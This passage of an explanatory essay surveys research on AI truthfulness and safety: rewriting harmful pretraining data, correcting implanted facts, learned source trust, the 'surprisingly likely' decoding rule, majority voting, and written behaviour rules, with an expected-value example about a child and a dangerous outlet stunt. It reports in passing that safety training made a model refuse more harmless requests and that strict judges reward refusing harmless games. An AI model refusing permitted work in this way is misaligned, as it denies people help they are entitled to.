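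The team turned the most harmful documents into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and into articles that teach the same lesson. They also scattered a marker through harmful passages so that, as the model generated text, software could discard any continuation likely to be followed by the marker.

In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, these measures together cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. Scores on standard tests did not fall, although the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The main drawback was having to generate over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. The benefit is also limited to what the classifiers detect. They may classify a cheerful page about a useless supplement as harmless and leave it in the corpus unchanged. A small model that rewrites medical text may also add popular errors.

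Deleting harmful text is simpler than rewriting it but seems to work worse. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and varied when the rewritten material first appeared. With ordinary sampling, the least safe base model was trained only on safe text. The safest were trained only on safe text for the first 20 or 60 per cent of training and on the rewritten material after that. When software used the marker to discard continuations, introducing the material from the start worked best.

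The model trained only on safe text also answered 6.0 per cent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7 per cent for the model trained with the rewritten material from the start. Sam's team links the safety result to earlier evidence that models which know little about harm comply more readily with harmful requests. Deleting every page about the outlet challenge would also delete the fire captain's warning, leaving the model with less information to draw on if a child proposed the stunt.

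Training a model on a corrected fact can leave it still endorsing the old one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then on a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked whether each answer was right, they answered yes to both. Nothing in the training text had indicated that the old answer was wrong.

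A model corrected in this way might tell one user that cracking knuckles is harmless and agree with another who says it causes arthritis. This complicates the advice to write corrections without repeating the myth. Some of the training text probably has to reject the myth explicitly, even if most of it just states the truth.

### Learning which sources to trust

Developers could let a model learn which sources are accurate instead of labelling them as good or bad. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether this happens by itself. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

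The first-stage text contained definitions, such as "*tag* xyz Cleopatra", and questions with answers, such as one stating that xyz was a queen. The tag was one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers, while definitions with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second string might identify abc as Socrates while the answers described somebody who had lived in Britain. The model could therefore learn that the first string came before useful information and the second before useless information.

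The second stage introduced new aliases, again with both strings, but no questions or answers. When the researchers then asked about the new people, the model answered better about those whose definitions carried the reliable string. The difference was small but held up across 20 runs with different random strings. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, since the model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well. Training had changed how much the model learned from each source, as well as what it knew.

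The cause is still unclear. The researchers found that learning a definition with the reliable string moved the model's weights in a direction more similar to the one needed to answer questions about that person. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as a kind of inference in which the source's reliability is the hypothesis that best explains the answers. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

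This kind of trust extends to a source's mistakes. When the strings predicted accuracy 95 per cent of the time, the model learned the reliable source's occasional false definitions more strongly than the unreliable source's occasional true ones. It ignored the strings when they predicted accuracy only half the time.

Outside the laboratory, a model has no answer key, so it can only judge a source by whether it agrees with the rest of the corpus, as in the earlier experiment with two groups of invented newspapers. Krasheninnikov's team warns that this may make conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings look well supported.

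These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that citing well-known people and institutions hardly changed how far a model believed an implanted claim. Differences in design could explain this. Krasheninnikov's model had just been trained on thousands of examples in which the tag predicted the right answer, whereas Slocum's had only the names' reputations from pretraining to go on. In Slocum's experiment, plausible claims were also implanted so successfully that citing a famous name could do little to increase belief. Revising the documents to state the claim more directly and consistently helped far more than making them look realistic.

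A developer therefore can't rely on a respected name to make a model learn a correction. Deliberately teaching the model which sources are reliable might work better, but it requires many questions with known correct answers. Krasheninnikov's team used only artificial data, so it is still unknown whether the effect is strong enough to matter in a real corpus.

### The surprisingly likely rule

Other methods leave the model alone and change how software picks an answer. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, proposes picking the answer that the question makes much more probable than it would otherwise be. The score of a response r to a question q is

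τ(r, q) = P(r | q) / P(r | "?")

The denominator is the probability that the model gives the response after only a question mark. It estimates how common the response is in general.

Suppose that after a question about cracking knuckles, a model gives "You will get arthritis" a probability of 2 per cent and "Your joints will just pop" 0.8 per cent. Picking the more probable answer returns the myth. Suppose also that after only a question mark, the model gives the same answers probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. Dividing each answer's first probability by its second gives the myth a score of 20 and the correct answer a score of 80, so picking the higher score returns the correct answer.

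The score depends heavily on the wording. "Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis" makes the same false claim but would hardly ever follow a bare question mark. If its probability is 0.01 per cent there and the same 2 per cent after the full question, it scores 200 and ranks first. The rule corrects for how common an answer is across all questions, which should help when a model says "Amsterdam" because Amsterdam is famous, but not for how common a myth is as the answer to one particular question.

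The idea comes from a method for polling crowds, in which people give their own answer and predict what others will say. Answers that are more common than predicted score higher. The method uses the fact that someone who knows a belief is a myth can often predict that most people hold it. A model's response to a question mark contains no comparable information.

Goel tested the rule by having base models choose among the reference answers in *TruthfulQA*:

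| Model | Most probable answer | Most probable, adjusted for length | Surprisingly likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

The largest gain is 24 points, for LLaMA-2 7B, but adjusting for length alone gives 20 of those points. Long answers tend to have low total probabilities, and the rule happens to correct for this too. The rule adds 4 to 7 points over the length-adjusted scores for the LLaMA models and 16 for GPT-2 XL.

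The rule raised LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy from 33 to 73 per cent in the category of general misconceptions. But it lowered the model's accuracy from 86 to 29 per cent on questions about logical falsehoods, from 60 to 10 on politics and from 75 to 8 on misinformation. Overall, it corrected 313 wrong answers and made 120 right ones wrong.

In many of the categories with large losses, the right answer is "I have no comment". That reply could follow almost any question, so it has a high probability after a bare question mark and therefore a low score. "Ask a doctor" would probably score low for the same reason. For someone with chest pain, it may be the best advice available, but this rule would tend to favour a more specific reply.

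The rule requires computing only one more probability for each candidate answer, but someone has to supply the candidates. Goel tested only base models from 2019 and 2023, and the results may not carry over to assistants because post-training has changed their probabilities.

### Why voting keeps a shared misconception

A popular way to improve a model's answers is to sample several and keep the most common one. This removes scattered mistakes, because no single wrong answer appears often, but it keeps a misconception that most of the samples share.

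Suppose a model repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis 70 per cent of the time and corrects it otherwise. The majority answer is the myth 84 per cent of the time with 5 samples and 98 per cent of the time with 25. Taking more samples brings the result closer to that of greedy decoding.

Agreement among twenty-five samples from a model shows which answer the model tends to give, not whether that answer is true. The samples all come from the same weights and the same corpus, so they lack the independence that lets twenty-five people who have examined the evidence separately correct each other's mistakes. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a survey of 116 works, states that agreement among repeated samples "supplies no independent witness".

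Polling different models is of limited help because their training data overlap. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) combined answers from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests, including *TruthfulQA*. A program trained to judge which answer to trust did 4.6 percentage points better than the best single model and 8.1 points better than a majority vote, so the vote did 3.5 points worse than the best model alone. The program needed about 3,200 questions with known answers for training, and Kallem notes that all the models sometimes fail together. The *TruthfulQA* figures may be unreliable because the paper describes using 1,000 questions from the test, which has only 817.

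Retrieval can give a model evidence it lacks, if the model can tell good pages from bad. Simple attempts have achieved little. Liu and colleagues had a model rate the trustworthiness of each retrieved document before revising its answers to *TruthfulQA*, and accuracy rose from 85.03 to 85.19 per cent, or about one more correct answer in 600. In a system Huang describes, keeping each passage's source label raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another. Repeated pages are an easier problem. Schuster and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method that removed most of the influence of repetition, at least in a controlled test.

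### Written rules and a dangerous challenge

Developers also write documents describing how their assistants should behave and use them in training. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. The constitution's factors for weighing possible harm include its probability, its severity and the vulnerability of the people involved. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, answers to factual questions should draw on evidence from reliable sources. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that put their safety ahead of other goals.

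A rule that tells a model to follow the consensus has to specify whose consensus counts. Most people who write about knuckle cracking may say it causes arthritis, even though most people who have studied the question do not. Without this distinction, the rule could lead the model to defend the myth.

A rule about truth has the same limit as a truth signal in a model's activations. When a child asks a voice assistant for a challenge, several answers contain nothing false:

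| Possible answer | Passes a truth filter? | Advisable for a child alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the outlet stunt as a challenge | Yes | No, it can cause a shock or a fire |
| Describe the stunt and add a warning | Yes | No, the child still learns how to do it |
| Refuse and say nothing more | Yes | Safe, but the child may look elsewhere |
| Suggest another balancing exercise with a shoe | Yes | Yes |

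To tell these answers apart, a rule has to consider what would happen if this person acted on them. In simplified form, the value of suggesting an action a to a user u is

value(a, u) = benefit(a, u) − Σ P(h | a, u) × severity(h)

where the sum covers each possible harm h. Suppose a challenge is worth 1 point of fun, a serious injury costs 100,000 points, and the stunt injures one child in 10,000. Its value is 1 − 10, or −9. The exercise with a shoe is just as much fun and almost free of risk, so its value is close to 1. The number of web pages that describe the stunt appears nowhere in the calculation. Truth still matters, because the estimates of risk have to be right.

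The value also depends on who is asking and what they ask for. A father who asks what the outlet challenge is because his son mentioned it needs a description clear enough to recognise it, and a filter that blocked every mention of the stunt would deny him that. A smart speaker in a family kitchen often can't tell whether the father or the child is talking, so its rule has to allow for the chance that it is the child. When the harm is severe, even a small chance is enough to make the average value negative. If only one listener in five were a child, and the stunt were worth 1 point and carried no risk for everybody else, the average would still be −1.

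Comparing actions also explains why a good rule asks for a safer alternative. Maini's team wrote such a rule for their refusal conversations: "When appropriate, offer a constructive alternative solution." The rule was for a training dataset, not a public assistant, but the same principle applies. Livdahl's daughter wanted something to do, and a refusal alone would not have given her anything.

A written rule affects answers only as far as training makes the model follow it. Judges can apply the rule when they compare answers, and the earlier experiment with Claude 2's reward model showed that even a short request for truthfulness changes which answers win. But "severe", "vulnerable" and "when appropriate" are open to interpretation, so a strict judge will reward refusals of harmless games and a lenient one will accept dangerous stunts that sound fun.
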